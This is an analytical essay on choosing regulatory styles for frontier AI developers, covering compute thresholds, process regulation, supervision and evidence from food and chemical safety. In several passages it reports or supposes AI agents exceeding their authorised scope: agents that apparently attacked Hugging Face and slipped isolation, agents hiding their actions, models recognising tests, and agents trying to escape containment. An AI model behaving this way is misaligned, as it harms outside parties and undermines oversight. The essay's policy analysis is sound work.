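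However, the count overstates how often the technology changes. It treats any rise in the score as a new leader, even one within the margin of error. GPT-5 lost the lead after 61 days to OpenAI's own GPT-5 Pro, which scored about half a point more. Epoch AI says that several reigns would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. The count also tracks models, not companies, so a firm that replaces its own model adds to the total without changing which company leads.

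Reasoning models were a deeper change. Since they arrived in September 2024, the top score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning, according to Epoch AI. Competitors copied the method so quickly that the industry stayed fairly uniform while its technology changed. A detailed training rule written in early 2024 would have suited most frontier developers at first, then gone out of date for nearly all of them at about the same time.

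Company policies change as well. Anthropic completely rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 24 February 2026. In the old version, the company pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

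If a regulator had copied the old policy into law, it would have been enforcing rules that the company itself had abandoned, which might have been a good thing. The company reportedly made the change because of competition, and nothing in that reason suggests that pausing had become technically obsolete. Coglianese and Lazer's stability condition concerns technology, not a company's change of mind. One of the main reasons to regulate firms is to stop them from dropping costly precautions under competitive pressure.

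### How a compute threshold ages

California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research had found models above this threshold to be especially dangerous. Most supporters saw the threshold as a rough proxy for the generation of models after GPT-4. Critics mainly feared that ordinary models would soon cross it as computing got cheaper. A later amendment therefore added a minimum training cost of $100 million.

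The figure began to miss important models almost at once. OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model, in September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini, yet by Epoch AI's index it was the most capable model in the world for the next 96 days.

GPT-5 broke the trend of each main GPT generation using about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Continuing that trend would have required about 10²⁷ operations for pretraining alone, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than even GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

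Reasoning methods made this possible. Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. In Epoch AI's example, a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, the same $2 million of post-training could give similar performance after $20 million of pretraining, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. These figures are rough, and the saving depends on the benchmark. OpenAI could in principle have applied the techniques to a bigger model, but Epoch AI believes that pressure from competitors left it too little time, and that it may also have lacked the data and spare computing power for experiments.

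Epoch AI's estimates show what a limit of 10²⁶ would do with three recent models.

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute | Index score | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.1 | Yes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 149.7 | No |

The threshold would cover only the model with the lowest score. By these estimates, Grok 4 used roughly 50 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V4-Pro without scoring higher. Epoch AI calls the compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and the three scores' margins of error overlap, so the true order of the models could be different. Even so, models of about the same ability fall on both sides of the threshold, and the compute estimates would have to be badly wrong to change that.

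In September 2025, Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs and guessed that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5. If so, one generation of models could fall below a fixed compute threshold and the next above it because of OpenAI's release schedule and the state of its research, regardless of how dangerous each generation is.

Updating the number would help with falling costs, but the regulator would also have to keep redefining what it counts. A developer may use a large model to write training data for a small one, and the law has to specify whether the large model's compute counts towards the small one's total. It also has to specify how to treat failed training runs and models that keep learning after release. Even a perfectly measured training total would leave out the part of a model's capability that comes after training, since a reasoning model tends to do better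 when it has more computing time to answer a question.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather decide whom to regulate by characteristics of the company, such as whether it spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They expect companies to change more slowly than models. OpenAI's history supports them. Its spending on computing for research and development grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, even as the compute for its flagship's final training run fell. A spending test would have covered OpenAI in both years. The $1 billion figure will become outdated too, but a legislator can follow a company's budget more easily than its training methods.

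### Practices that stay the same

The usual reply to Coglianese and Crum is that some precautions, such as basic information security, are stable enough to prescribe even though models change rapidly. Companies protected valuable files with two-step logins, restricted access and records of who copied what long before chatbots existed. An unreleased model is also a valuable file, and it needs the same protection however it was trained. Ball and Ramakrishnan likewise observe that some serious risks, such as the theft of a secret algorithm or sabotage by a poorly vetted employee, don't come from a model's features.

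Coglianese and Crum accept a version of this, allowing targeted prescription where the right practice is obvious. They suggest, for example, that a law might require a chatbot to give crisis hotline details when a user asks how to harm themselves. They would still want a risk-management system alongside such rules to look for problems that nobody has listed.

A regulator can test a proposed requirement by asking whether it would have made sense for GPT-4 in 2023 and would still make sense for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 2026. Requiring two-step login for staff who can change an unreleased model passes, even though DeepSeek later publishes the weights. The 10²⁶ threshold fails, and so does a permanent duty of secrecy, because it would ban open weights. A legislature may want that ban, but it should decide on it openly.

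A precaution can pass this test and still be insufficient. Isolating test systems is a standard security practice, but OpenAI's attempt did not stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face from messaging one another. A law can safely require isolation, but the methods that achieve it may have to change as often as the models do.

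## Reading a regulatory style from the two answers

If it cost nothing to find, monitor and enforce a good rule, a government could choose any regulatory style. *Management-Based Regulation* takes this starting point from the economist Ronald Coase. A regulator with no such costs could write an infinitely detailed prescriptive rule that suited every factory and changed whenever the technology did. It could also tax each unit of harm at exactly the right rate, or read every firm's plan and know at once whether it was good enough and whether the firm was following it.

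Regulators have limited money and staff, so Coglianese and Lazer look for the regulatory style that achieves a given goal at the lowest total cost, counting both what firms spend on complying and what the government spends on choosing and enforcing the rule. They assume that a firm can generally work out how to reduce a harm more cheaply than the government can. But the firm has little reason to pay for other people's safety or to reveal what it knows, so the government needs a way to use the firm's knowledge without relying on its goodwill.

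Each style requires the government to know something different. To enforce a performance standard, it must be able to measure the harm. To write a prescriptive rule, it must know which precautions work in each kind of firm. If finding this out costs $1 million for each kind of factory, the regulator spends $1 million to cover a hundred identical factories but $100 million to cover a hundred different ones, and has to pay again each time the technology changes. Under process regulation the firm does this research itself, but the government must be able to judge how well the firm did it.

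### The four cells

Measurement cost and homogeneity together give a matrix with four cells.

| | Firms alike, technology stable | Firms differ, or technology changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm cheap to measure** | Performance-based or prescriptive | Performance-based |
| **Harm costly to measure** | Prescriptive | Process |

When the harm is cheap to measure and firms are alike, a performance standard may have little cost advantage over a prescriptive rule. In an example from the Transportation Research Board committee, the US Environmental Protection Agency cut an emissions limit for engines by nearly 90% in 2007. Most manufacturers had to fit catalytic converters because no other available method met the limit. A rule requiring converters would have had much the same effect at first.

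A performance standard has a clear advantage when the harm is easy to measure but firms differ. For example, the same agency limits how much mercury a power plant may emit per unit of energy. Instruments can measure mercury in the flue gases, and each plant can choose its own equipment and operating methods.

Pipeline corrosion is a case where prescription works better. A regulator can't judge operators by waiting for pipes to rupture, but engineers understand how steel pipes corrode from the outside. They can prevent this corrosion almost anywhere by running a low-voltage current through the pipe, and US and Canadian regulators require operators to do so.

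Process regulation suits harms that are hard to measure in industries whose firms differ from one another or change quickly. A disaster on an offshore platform, for example, can result from a combination of equipment, staffing and daily decisions found only on that platform. Bamberger (2006) found that regulators had responded similarly to complex risks in capital markets, data security and homeland security, by setting broad goals and giving firms wide discretion over how to interpret and achieve them, though the popularity of this approach is not evidence that it works.

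### Three hazards from frontier AI

Coglianese and Lazer note that a problem can have several parts, some easy to measure and some involving similar firms, and that a regulator can apply their analysis to each part, so a whole industry need not go in one cell. This suits frontier AI, for which *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) identified three difficulties: dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, people can misuse a released model despite its safeguards, and capabilities can spread widely. Examples include an agent that exceeds its authority, a model that answers dangerous biology questions and the theft of a model's weights. Coglianese and Lazer wrote in 2003, before such models existed, so placing these three hazards in their matrix takes some judgement.

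Theft of weights is hard to measure because a thief copies them and leaves the original in place, so the developer may never notice. If a regulator penalised developers for each theft they reported, those with the worst detection would look the best. The regulator could hire a team to attempt a break-in, but one team's failure would be weak evidence about what a foreign intelligence service could do. The standard precautions are much the same for all developers that keep their weights secret, and they change slowly. Theft therefore belongs in the prescriptive cell, at least for those precautions. Defences against the most capable attackers are less settled, and a developer that followed a fixed list could still be vulnerable to such attackers.

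The best regulatory style for dangerous biology answers depends on the aim of the law. If the aim is only that models should refuse such questions, a performance standard fits well, because the refusal rate is easy to measure and developers can raise it in several ways. But if the aim is to prevent biological attacks, process regulation fits better, because the refusal rate is a poor proxy for that risk. A regulator could reasonably do both by setting a minimum refusal rate and requiring developers to look for dangers that the refusal test misses.

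An agent acting beyond its authorised scope is the hardest of the three hazards to regulate. OpenAI did not find out that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended, and an agent that hid its actions better might escape notice for longer. Tests before release are an unreliable substitute for detecting these actions in use, because models can recognise when they are being tested. Developers also give their agents different tools and permissions, which change as the agents take on longer tasks. This hazard fits the process cell because each developer is best placed to work out what its own agents could reach and how to stop them.

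None of these placements is permanent.

| Hazard | Style indicated now | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Prescriptive | If new methods of attack defeat the standard precautions every few months, process |
| Dangerous biology answers | Performance-based for the answers, process for the attacks | If models recognise the test or its questions leak, process for both |
| Agent beyond its authorised scope | Process | If a count of unauthorised actions reliably predicts serious incidents, performance-based; if one containment method works for everyone for years, prescriptive |

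US offshore regulators are already trying to improve measurement in this way. They enlisted federal statisticians to run a confidential system for reporting near misses on oil and gas platforms. The Transportation Research Board committee suggests that analysts might find events in these data linked closely enough to catastrophes to serve as proxies. The regulator could then write performance standards for those events. For AI, the equivalent might be an agent trying to leave a test environment and being blocked by the developer's controls. Even if near misses predict catastrophes too weakly to support an enforceable limit, the committee thinks the data could help a regulator see whether its rules are having any effect.

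A regulator also needs the legal power to change styles when the facts change. Prescriptive rules can stay current by referring to standards that an industry body updates regularly. But in the United States, as the committee points out, an agency must ordinarily amend its regulation before firms have to follow a newer version. If an amendment takes two years, prescription may be unsuitable even for a hazard whose technology is fairly stable.

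### Elimination does not show that process regulation works

Coglianese and Lazer caption their matrix of the three styles "Necessary Conditions for Effective Use." In the cell where the harm is costly to measure and firms differ, performance standards and prescriptive rules will probably both work badly. Process regulation may work badly there too, since the matrix gives only necessary conditions, and the regulator may then have no effective option.

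Coglianese and Lazer see a strong theoretical justification for process regulation in this cell, "all other things being equal", but they describe its benefits as only potential. To realize them, the regulator has to find a way to make firms take the public's interests seriously when they plan, and then carry out plans that may cost them money.

The caption is also too strict in one respect. Coglianese and Lazer say in a footnote that good management, compelled by law, may sometimes achieve more than the available technology even where firms are alike. So a regulator that prescribes precautions against theft of model weights could also require developers to manage that risk without contradicting the matrix.

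Their article ends with a more serious warning, that the conditions that make it hard for a government to prescribe technology or set performance standards may also make it hard to tell what good management is. Suppose an inspector reads a developer's plan for containing its agents. She can't check the plan against the number of escapes, because serious ones are rare and may be hidden. She also can't compare it with an accepted design, because developers haven't settled on one. The regulator chose process regulation because it lacked this knowledge, but its inspector needs some of it to enforce the rule.

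However, it takes less knowledge to recognise a bad plan than to design a good one. An inspector who could not design a containment system may still notice that nobody is on duty at night to shut the agents down, or that staff ignore the plan. If one developer's plan covers a danger that another's leaves out, she can ask the second developer why. So process regulation can probably catch obvious neglect. The evidence from food and chemical safety is mixed on whether it can do more.

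### The number of firms and other missing factors

Homogeneity matters in the theory because studying many different firms is expensive, but a regulator can study each firm when there are only a few. At $1 million per study, as in the earlier example, studying five developers with nothing in common would cost only $5 million. Bennett, in *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, counts three to six US companies at the frontier, fewer than the five to ten that Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated. A regulator could afford to write separate rules for each, and could require one containment system at OpenAI and a different one at Anthropic.

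Rules written for individual developers can accommodate differences between firms, which answers half of the objection to prescription, but they will still go out of date when a developer changes its methods. Such rules also encourage bargaining and favouritism, and a new company can't know in advance which rules it will face.

Advance approval is also more practical when there are few firms. Coglianese and Lazer observe that approving plans in advance becomes prohibitively expensive when there are many sites relative to the regulator's resources. Canada required fish processors to get approval for their food-safety plans, whereas the US Food and Drug Administration, which had less money, reviewed plans only afterwards. With a handful of frontier developers, a regulator could afford to review each plan, or even a full safety case, before a risky activity began.

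Severity also affects the choice. Coglianese and Lazer take the goal of a regulation as given and ask how to achieve it cheaply, but whether a measurement is too expensive depends on what is at stake. A test that cost $50 million a year would be a small price for preventing a pandemic but far too much for preventing minor injuries. Severe harm can therefore justify research and measurement that would move a hazard into a different cell. If the harm is also irreversible, correcting the rule after the first failure would be too late. The regulator then has good reason to combine styles, so that a mistake in one doesn't lead directly to disaster.

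Firms' own motives may reduce the need for any rule. The Transportation Research Board committee notes that an airline has a strong interest in safety because passengers would avoid planes that often crashed. A frontier developer wants to prevent the theft of its weights because they are among its most valuable assets, although it would suffer only part of the harm if a thief used them in an attack. It has less commercial reason to stop a model from answering dangerous biology questions, since most victims of an attack would not be its customers. It also gains from giving its agents more freedom to work, while outsiders may suffer when those agents exceed their authority.

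The regulator's skills may decide whether a theoretically suitable style works in practice. The US pipeline regulator had trouble hiring and keeping people who could assess management programmes, partly because companies paid more. Many of its inspectors were used to checklists. Canada's energy regulator reported that one audit of an operator's management systems could take nearly a year with its existing staff. At the median pace since GPT-4, the lead on Epoch AI's index would change about seven times during such an audit.

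Because so much depends on these circumstances, the National Academies' *Summary Assessment*, the final chapter of the Transportation Research Board's study, criticises the "simplistic and often misconstrued lists" of advantages and disadvantages used to compare styles. The 2007 emissions limit, a performance standard, left engine makers almost no choice of method, while a prescriptive rule can let a firm substitute any precaution it proves to be as good. A list that described performance standards as flexible and prescriptive rules as rigid would be wrong in both cases. The chapter adds that claims about the styles are too often anecdotal, and that there is little systematic research on which styles work under which conditions.

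The matrix is better than such a list because it makes the choice depend on facts about the industry. But evidence for the matrix is also scarce. Coglianese and Lazer tested their theory against only three US programmes, all examples of process regulation, and acknowledge that this is not a complete empirical test. The matrix is most useful for ruling out bad choices.

### Wills's case for supervision

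Supervision is an alternative to process regulation for the hardest cell. Wills proposes it in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*. Under supervision, officials have broad powers to obtain information from a company and wide discretion over how to respond. Bank supervisors already work this way. They can read internal documents, interview employees at every level, evaluate new products before launch and require changes when they see a worrying pattern.

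For frontier AI, Wills would have the legislature ban certain activities unless a developer submits to supervision. His example is training a model with computing power above a set threshold, though a test based on the company's spending might stay useful for longer. Developers would then report regularly on their activities, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could ask for more information, sit in on meetings and find out how a company uses unreleased models internally. At first they might only spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, order changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

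Process regulation leaves most of the detailed knowledge inside the firm and has inspectors check the firm's reasoning. Wills wants officials to acquire much of that knowledge themselves. If they succeed, they may eventually learn enough to measure a harm or prescribe a precaution, which would move the hazard to a cell where regulation is easier. Under Wills's approach, though, companies can't always tell in advance what supervisors will require.

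Wills's longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, sets three conditions for using supervision: no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve it. The last condition is needed because ruling out the alternatives doesn't show that supervision would work. It is also the hardest to establish for frontier AI. Nobody has yet supervised these developers in the way Wills describes, so the main evidence comes from industries such as banking and nuclear power.

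Bennett builds on Wills and gives two further reasons to think the approach suits AI. Companies can game reports more easily when they know exactly what the regulator will ask, but supervisors can ask for anything relevant. Scheduled tests around a release may miss dangers that arise during development, when a company uses its newest models for its own research. He thinks the cost is manageable because there are so few developers. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned a team of 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Teams of that size for five frontier developers would total 75 to 100 people.

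In practice, supervision and process regulation overlap. Bennett explains that the Federal Reserve mainly checks whether a bank has sound processes for managing risk. It examines the underlying data itself only on important questions or when it suspects the bank has misled it. An AI supervisor might likewise begin by auditing a developer's risk management, then try to reproduce a surprising safety evaluation. A legislature could therefore require developers to plan how they will manage risk and have supervisors enforce that duty.

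Both Wills and Bennett take the risk of capture seriously. Supervisors who work closely with a company may come to share its outlook, or hope for a much better-paid job there. Bennett considers capture the one major problem that supervision makes worse, because supervisors have so much discretion. He also concedes that AI has no agreed measure of safety comparable to the estimated frequency of core damage in a nuclear reactor. He thinks this strengthens the case for flexible supervision over fixed rules. But it also weakens the case for trusting the supervisors, because Coglianese and Lazer's warning about good management applies equally to good supervision, and outsiders would have no agreed way to tell whether supervisors were doing a good job.

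The US government has recently exercised discretion over frontier models without the legal framework Wills proposes. According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department imposed export controls when Anthropic released Fable 5 and forced the company to disable the model. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. ARI, an advocacy group, complains in its policy blueprint *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration regularly prevents releases on "unspecified criteria". These interventions were fast, but developers had no published standard to prepare for. Wills's proposal would at least give officials a statutory mandate and regular access to information before a crisis.

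Lawfare prefers a supervised self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry under a government agency. US securities dealers already have one, FINRA. Such a body could draw on the developers' expertise and might update its rules faster than a legislature. But it would have only a handful of members, so each developer would have a large say in the rules that bind it, and the agency would still need enough expertise to know when to overrule the body.

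## Getting firms to plan and to carry out their plans

Process regulation of AI agents would require a developer to find out what its agents could reach and how to stop them, and then to pay for controls that may slow its own work. A developer might do the first without the second, or only pretend to do either. Coglianese and Lazer model this decision in *Management-Based Regulation* and find that penalising firms more heavily for ignoring their plans can make them less willing to plan honestly.

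### Two decisions and two penalties

In the first stage of the model, the firm decides whether to plan. It knows what planning will cost, *Cp*, but not what the plan will recommend. If it doesn't plan, it faces an expected penalty, *P1*, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. For example, a $100 million fine that a firm has a 10% chance of paying is an expected penalty of $10 million. In the second stage, a firm that has planned learns *M*, its payoff from carrying out the plan. *M* is positive if carrying out the plan benefits the firm more than it costs, and negative if most of the benefit goes to other people. A firm that ignores its plan faces an expected penalty, *P2*.

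These definitions give the firm's payoff from each course of action.

| What the firm does | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Doesn't plan | −*P1* |
| Plans and carries out the plan | *M* − *Cp* |
| Plans and ignores the plan | −*P2* − *Cp* |

Once the firm has a plan, it can't recover the cost of planning, so it compares *M* with −*P2* and carries out the plan if *M* is higher. Before planning, it has to guess how that decision will turn out. In one of Coglianese and Lazer's examples, a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million and a 90% chance that it will reveal nothing worth doing. Without regulation, the expected payoff, E(*M*), is $100,000, and the firm plans if planning costs less than that.

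Which penalties the government needs depends on how far the firm's interests overlap with the public's. Coglianese and Lazer distinguish four scenarios.

| Scenario | Before planning | After planning | What the government must enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Firm expects to gain: E(*M*) > *Cp* | Plan pays: *M* > 0 | Nothing |
| B | Firm expects to lose: E(*M*) < *Cp* | Plan pays: *M* > 0 | Planning |
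| C | Firm expects to gain: E(*M*) > *Cp* | Plan loses money: *M* < 0 | Implementation |
| D | Firm expects to lose: E(*M*) < *Cp* | Plan loses money: *M* < 0 | Both |

Scenario A is the theory behind voluntary schemes such as the EU's Eco-Management and Audit Scheme, where firms look for pollution because it can be a sign of waste. In scenario B, a firm looks for savings only because the law requires it to, but it acts on the ones it finds. The government could also subsidise the search, for example with free training. In scenario C, a firm plans in the hope of saving money and finds that the changes would cost more than they save.

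Coglianese and Lazer think scenario D is probably the most common, and their example is food safety. Investigators find it hard to trace contaminated food back to one plant, so a plant doesn't bear the full cost of the illness it causes and has too little reason to look for hazards or remove them.

A frontier developer could be in different scenarios for different hazards. It already has commercial reasons to protect its model weights, so requiring it to look for security holes may be enough to get many of them closed. Containing agents may cost the developer more than it gains, which is closer to scenario D. A regulator can't be sure in advance which scenario applies, because nobody knows *M* until the firm has planned, and even then the firm knows it better than anyone else.

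### How a heavier penalty can backfire

As an invented example, suppose planning costs a developer $5 million and carrying out the plan would leave it $40 million worse off (*Cp* = 5, *M* = −40). To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the developer can guess both figures beforehand.

| | *P2* = 15 | *P2* = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of planning and carrying out the plan | 45 | 45 |
| Cost of planning and ignoring the plan | 20 | 55 |
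| What the developer does if it plans | Ignores the plan | Carries it out |
| *P1* needed to make it plan | More than 20 | More than 45 |

With the lower *P2*, the developer would rather pay 15 than spend 40 on controls. Raising *P2* to 50 solves that problem but makes planning more expensive, because a developer that plans now pays for the controls. If the regulator leaves *P1* at 30, a developer that used to plan and ignore the result will stop planning.

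In general, the developer plans only if *P1* is greater than *Cp* plus the smaller of *P2* and the loss from carrying out the plan. So raising *P2* above 40 doesn't discourage planning any further. Even if *P2* were 500, the regulator would need a *P1* of just over 45.

The public may lose little when that developer stops planning, because it was not going to act on its plan anyway. But the same penalty can also discourage firms that would have found something useful. In Coglianese and Lazer's example, the firm has a 10% chance of finding a way to save $1 million that would also benefit the public. They add a 10% chance that planning will uncover a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator will force the firm to adopt it at a cost of $2 million. The expected payoff from planning then falls from a gain of $100,000 to a loss of $100,000, so the firm doesn't plan and the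 saving is never found.

In the model, a developer either plans or doesn't, but a firm can also write a sham plan designed to find nothing. Suppose a sham costs the developer 1, a developer with no plan always pays 60, and an inspector who recognises a sham imposes the same 60. When *P2* is 15, an honest plan costs the developer 20, so the sham is cheaper unless the inspector has at least a 32% chance of recognising it. When *P2* is 50, an honest plan costs 45, and the inspector needs a 73% chance. A regulator that punishes ignored plans more heavily therefore has to become much better at recognising shams.

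Coglianese and Lazer also warn that a firm that discovers a measure that would benefit the public but be costly for itself has reason to hide the discovery. They conclude that a duty to carry out plans will work only if the regulator can also see how the firm planned.

A government can encourage firms to be candid by promising not to use their own documents against them. Coglianese and Lazer report that government has tried to assure firms that it will generally not use their environmental audits this way. Such a promise makes it less risky for firms to plan honestly, but the government loses some of its best evidence against a firm that found a hazard and did nothing. A narrower promise might cover only hazards that the firm reports and then fixes by an agreed date.

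### Bad plans and cleaner meat

The US hazard-planning rules for meat plants, HACCP, require firms to plan and to follow their plans, and the Department of Agriculture keeps inspectors in every plant. Yet when the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000–01, it found significant violations in 44. In 42 of those plants, the hazard analysis was incomplete. Coglianese and Lazer take these figures from a 2002 report by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

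The 47 plants were slightly less than 1% of those the department inspects, and Coglianese and Lazer don't say how it chose them. If it chose them at random, the result would imply that at least four in five plants were in violation, but the true share could be much lower if it chose plants it already suspected.

The department sampled meat for *Salmonella* before and after it introduced the rules and found that prevalence had fallen by about 10 to 60%, depending on the product. Even incomplete plans may have helped, by leading plants to clean their equipment more often or keep their meat colder. But the department had introduced limits on *Salmonella* along with the planning duty, so this performance standard may have caused much of the decline. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that such before-and-after figures don't control for other causes.

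The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also recorded a 23% drop in the combined incidence of seven bacterial infections between 1996 and 2001. This is a closer measure of the harm the government wanted to reduce, but the drop is even harder to attribute to changes at meat plants, since people also catch these infections from other foods and through careless cooking.

Fish processors had much less supervision. The Food and Drug Administration visited each one only once a year and examined a single product line. About half the time, that line wasn't running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Three years after the rules took effect, most processors' plans still violated them. The agency saw better sanitary practices, but it had not tracked pathogens in seafood as the Department of Agriculture had in meat.

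An AI regulator trying to prevent catastrophes would be worse off than the meat inspectors. It could find that 44 of 47 plans were inadequate, but it could not check whether the plans had helped anyway, because it would have no equivalent of the *Salmonella* samples.

### Evidence from chemical plants

The evidence on chemical accidents is weaker. Coglianese and Lazer cite an analysis in which damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997. However, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration adopted its process rule in 1992, halfway through that period, and the Environmental Protection Agency finalised a similar one in 1996, too late to explain more than a small part of the fall. Coglianese and Lazer also report general agreement that the two programmes improved safety practices, and support for them from both industry and unions. This is some evidence that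 the programmes worked, but firms and unions might also support a rule that mostly produced documents.

Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* summarises a Harvard conference where researchers presented better-controlled studies. Paul Kleindorfer had analysed nearly 2,000 accidents at more than 15,000 chemical facilities and found that economic conditions, regulation and the surrounding community all had important effects on accident and injury rates. An industry's accident record can therefore improve for reasons unrelated to its plans.

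One participant guessed that the paperwork for the Environmental Protection Agency's rule took industry close to 100,000 hours of management time a year and cost tens of millions of dollars. Spread over 15,000 facilities, the time comes to less than seven hours each. If the guess was right, the burden on a typical plant was small, but seven hours a year is very little time to spend preventing a chemical disaster.

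### What toxics planning achieved

Massachusetts has come closest to testing a planning requirement by itself. Its Toxics Use Reduction Act requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to study that use and write a plan to reduce it. A state-authorised planner must certify the plan, but the firm doesn't have to carry it out and the public can't read it. In the model's terms, the state sets *P1* above zero and *P2* at zero, on the theory that firms will adopt whatever saves them money.

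In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. This fits the theory, though the facilities were reporting on themselves, and "at least some" could mean one cheap project out of ten. Massachusetts claimed that the programme was at least partly responsible for a 41% fall in firms' use of toxic chemicals between 1990 and 1999 and an 87% fall in toxic emissions. Emissions fell by more than the national average, but they also did so in many other New England states, which had no comparable programme. Whatever caused those falls, such as factories closing or customers wanting cleaner products, could also have reduced emissions in Massachusetts.

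Bennear (2007) makes a better comparison in *Are management-based regulations effective?* Fourteen states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. Bennear used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare changes at plants subject to these laws with changes at other plants. A nationwide trend would affect both groups, so it should not produce a difference between them. The plants subject to the laws cut their toxic releases more and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source.

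The size of the effect is less clear. According to Coglianese and Nash, an earlier version of the study found that regulated plants reduced toxic chemicals by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants. In their summary, they don't compare this reduction with the plants' earlier releases or say how long the difference lasted. A cut of 60,000 pounds would be 60% of releases at a plant that released 100,000 pounds, but less than 1% at one that released 10 million. If firms found the easy reductions in their first plan and few afterwards, the benefit of planning again each year would be smaller than the average.

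The plants also reported their own releases, a problem that a large sample can't fix. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. A planning law might lead a plant to measure its pollution properly for the first time and report more, or to report less because it expects attention. Bennear's result is still the best evidence that compulsory planning can change what firms do, but it concerns a harm that firms can measure by weight and often save money by reducing. It doesn't show that developers would adopt expensive controls against rare disasters.

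Bennear and Coglianese, in *Flexible Environmental Regulation*, later described the gains from flexible regulation as "marginal and at times only potential", and left open whether those gains justify using it more. Flexible regulation includes performance standards and emissions trading as well as planning duties.

### Whether compulsion works as well as commitment

Studies of firms that manage themselves well can exaggerate what a law would achieve by forcing other firms to copy them. In a study described by Coglianese and Nash, Robert Kagan and his colleagues compared pulp and paper mills in four countries. Mills whose managers were committed to environmental protection did better than those that complied reluctantly. A formal management system may have helped the committed managers, or their commitment may have been enough without one. If commitment is what matters, a law requiring a reluctant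 firm to install the same system will produce the required documents but few of the benefits.

Voluntary programmes have a similar problem. About 300 metal-finishing firms joined a programme that the Environmental Protection Agency launched in 1998. They had cut their pollution since 1992, but many of those cuts came before the launch, and Jason Scott Johnston concluded that the programme itself had a limited effect at best.

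Richard Andrews and his colleagues came closer to studying compulsion. They surveyed 3,200 manufacturing facilities. Those that had adopted an environmental management system because a customer required it reported more improvement in energy use, recycling, and spills and leaks than those with no system and no such customer. The two groups did not differ on other measures. These results are also self-reported, and a supplier might exaggerate to please its customer, but the pattern is plausible. Planning seems to help with waste and carelessness, which are often cheap to fix.

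Many participants at the Harvard conference doubted that a duty to manage would by itself bring about the biggest environmental improvements, which they thought require large investments or a different business strategy. They wanted prescriptive rules or strict performance standards for that purpose. A developer asked to keep a profitable agent off the internet would face this kind of cost, so a planning duty may need a specific requirement alongside it.

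### Recognising a paper plan

A firm can comply on paper in several ways, and each leaves different evidence. It may leave hazards out of its plan because it doesn't want to pay to remove them. Coglianese and Lazer note that firms have little reason to list a danger that inspectors are unlikely to notice, especially if the remedy is expensive. Those are often the dangers that process regulation relies on firms to find. A firm may also write a good plan and follow it only during inspections, or falsify its records of what it did.

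An inspector can start by checking how the firm made its plan. If the firm hired people with the right training and can produce their working notes, it has probably studied the problem. Coglianese and Lazer think such evidence of effort may be enough in scenario B, where the firm will want to use what it learns. This evidence is less useful in scenarios C and D, because a firm may study a hazard thoroughly and then conceal its conclusion. In those scenarios, the inspector needs the underlying data and enough expertise to tell whether the plan follows from them.

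An inspector could compare a frontier developer's plan with messages its engineers wrote before anyone knew an inspector would read them. If staff reported that an agent had tried to leave its test environment, but the risk analysis published a month later didn't mention escapes, the developer would need to explain the omission. The inspector could also pick a few alerts at random from the monitoring logs and check whether anyone responded as the plan requires. Coglianese and Lazer suggest legal protection for whistleblowers and penalties for false data, which would both help the inspector find what the developer had kept out of the files.

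How often an inspector needs to visit depends on what she is checking. An occasional visit to a food plant will show whether the owner has bought a refrigerator, but workers may clean the surfaces only while she is watching. Similarly, an AI developer can't easily remove a secure data centre between visits, but it can switch off a filter to save computing power as soon as she leaves. Continuous logs would partly replace her presence if the developer couldn't alter them.

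Even permanent on-site inspection fails if the inspectors can't judge the plan. The Department of Agriculture's inspectors could check whether a meat plant followed its plan but generally lacked the training in microbiology to assess the plan itself. Officials in the two largest inspection offices estimated that reviewing every plan in their areas would take up to five more years. Until then, plants would be using plans that no qualified person had examined, and any plant that changed its process would need another review. The department also had no uniform criteria for recognising repeat violations, partly because violations concerned different plans and were hard to record in one system.

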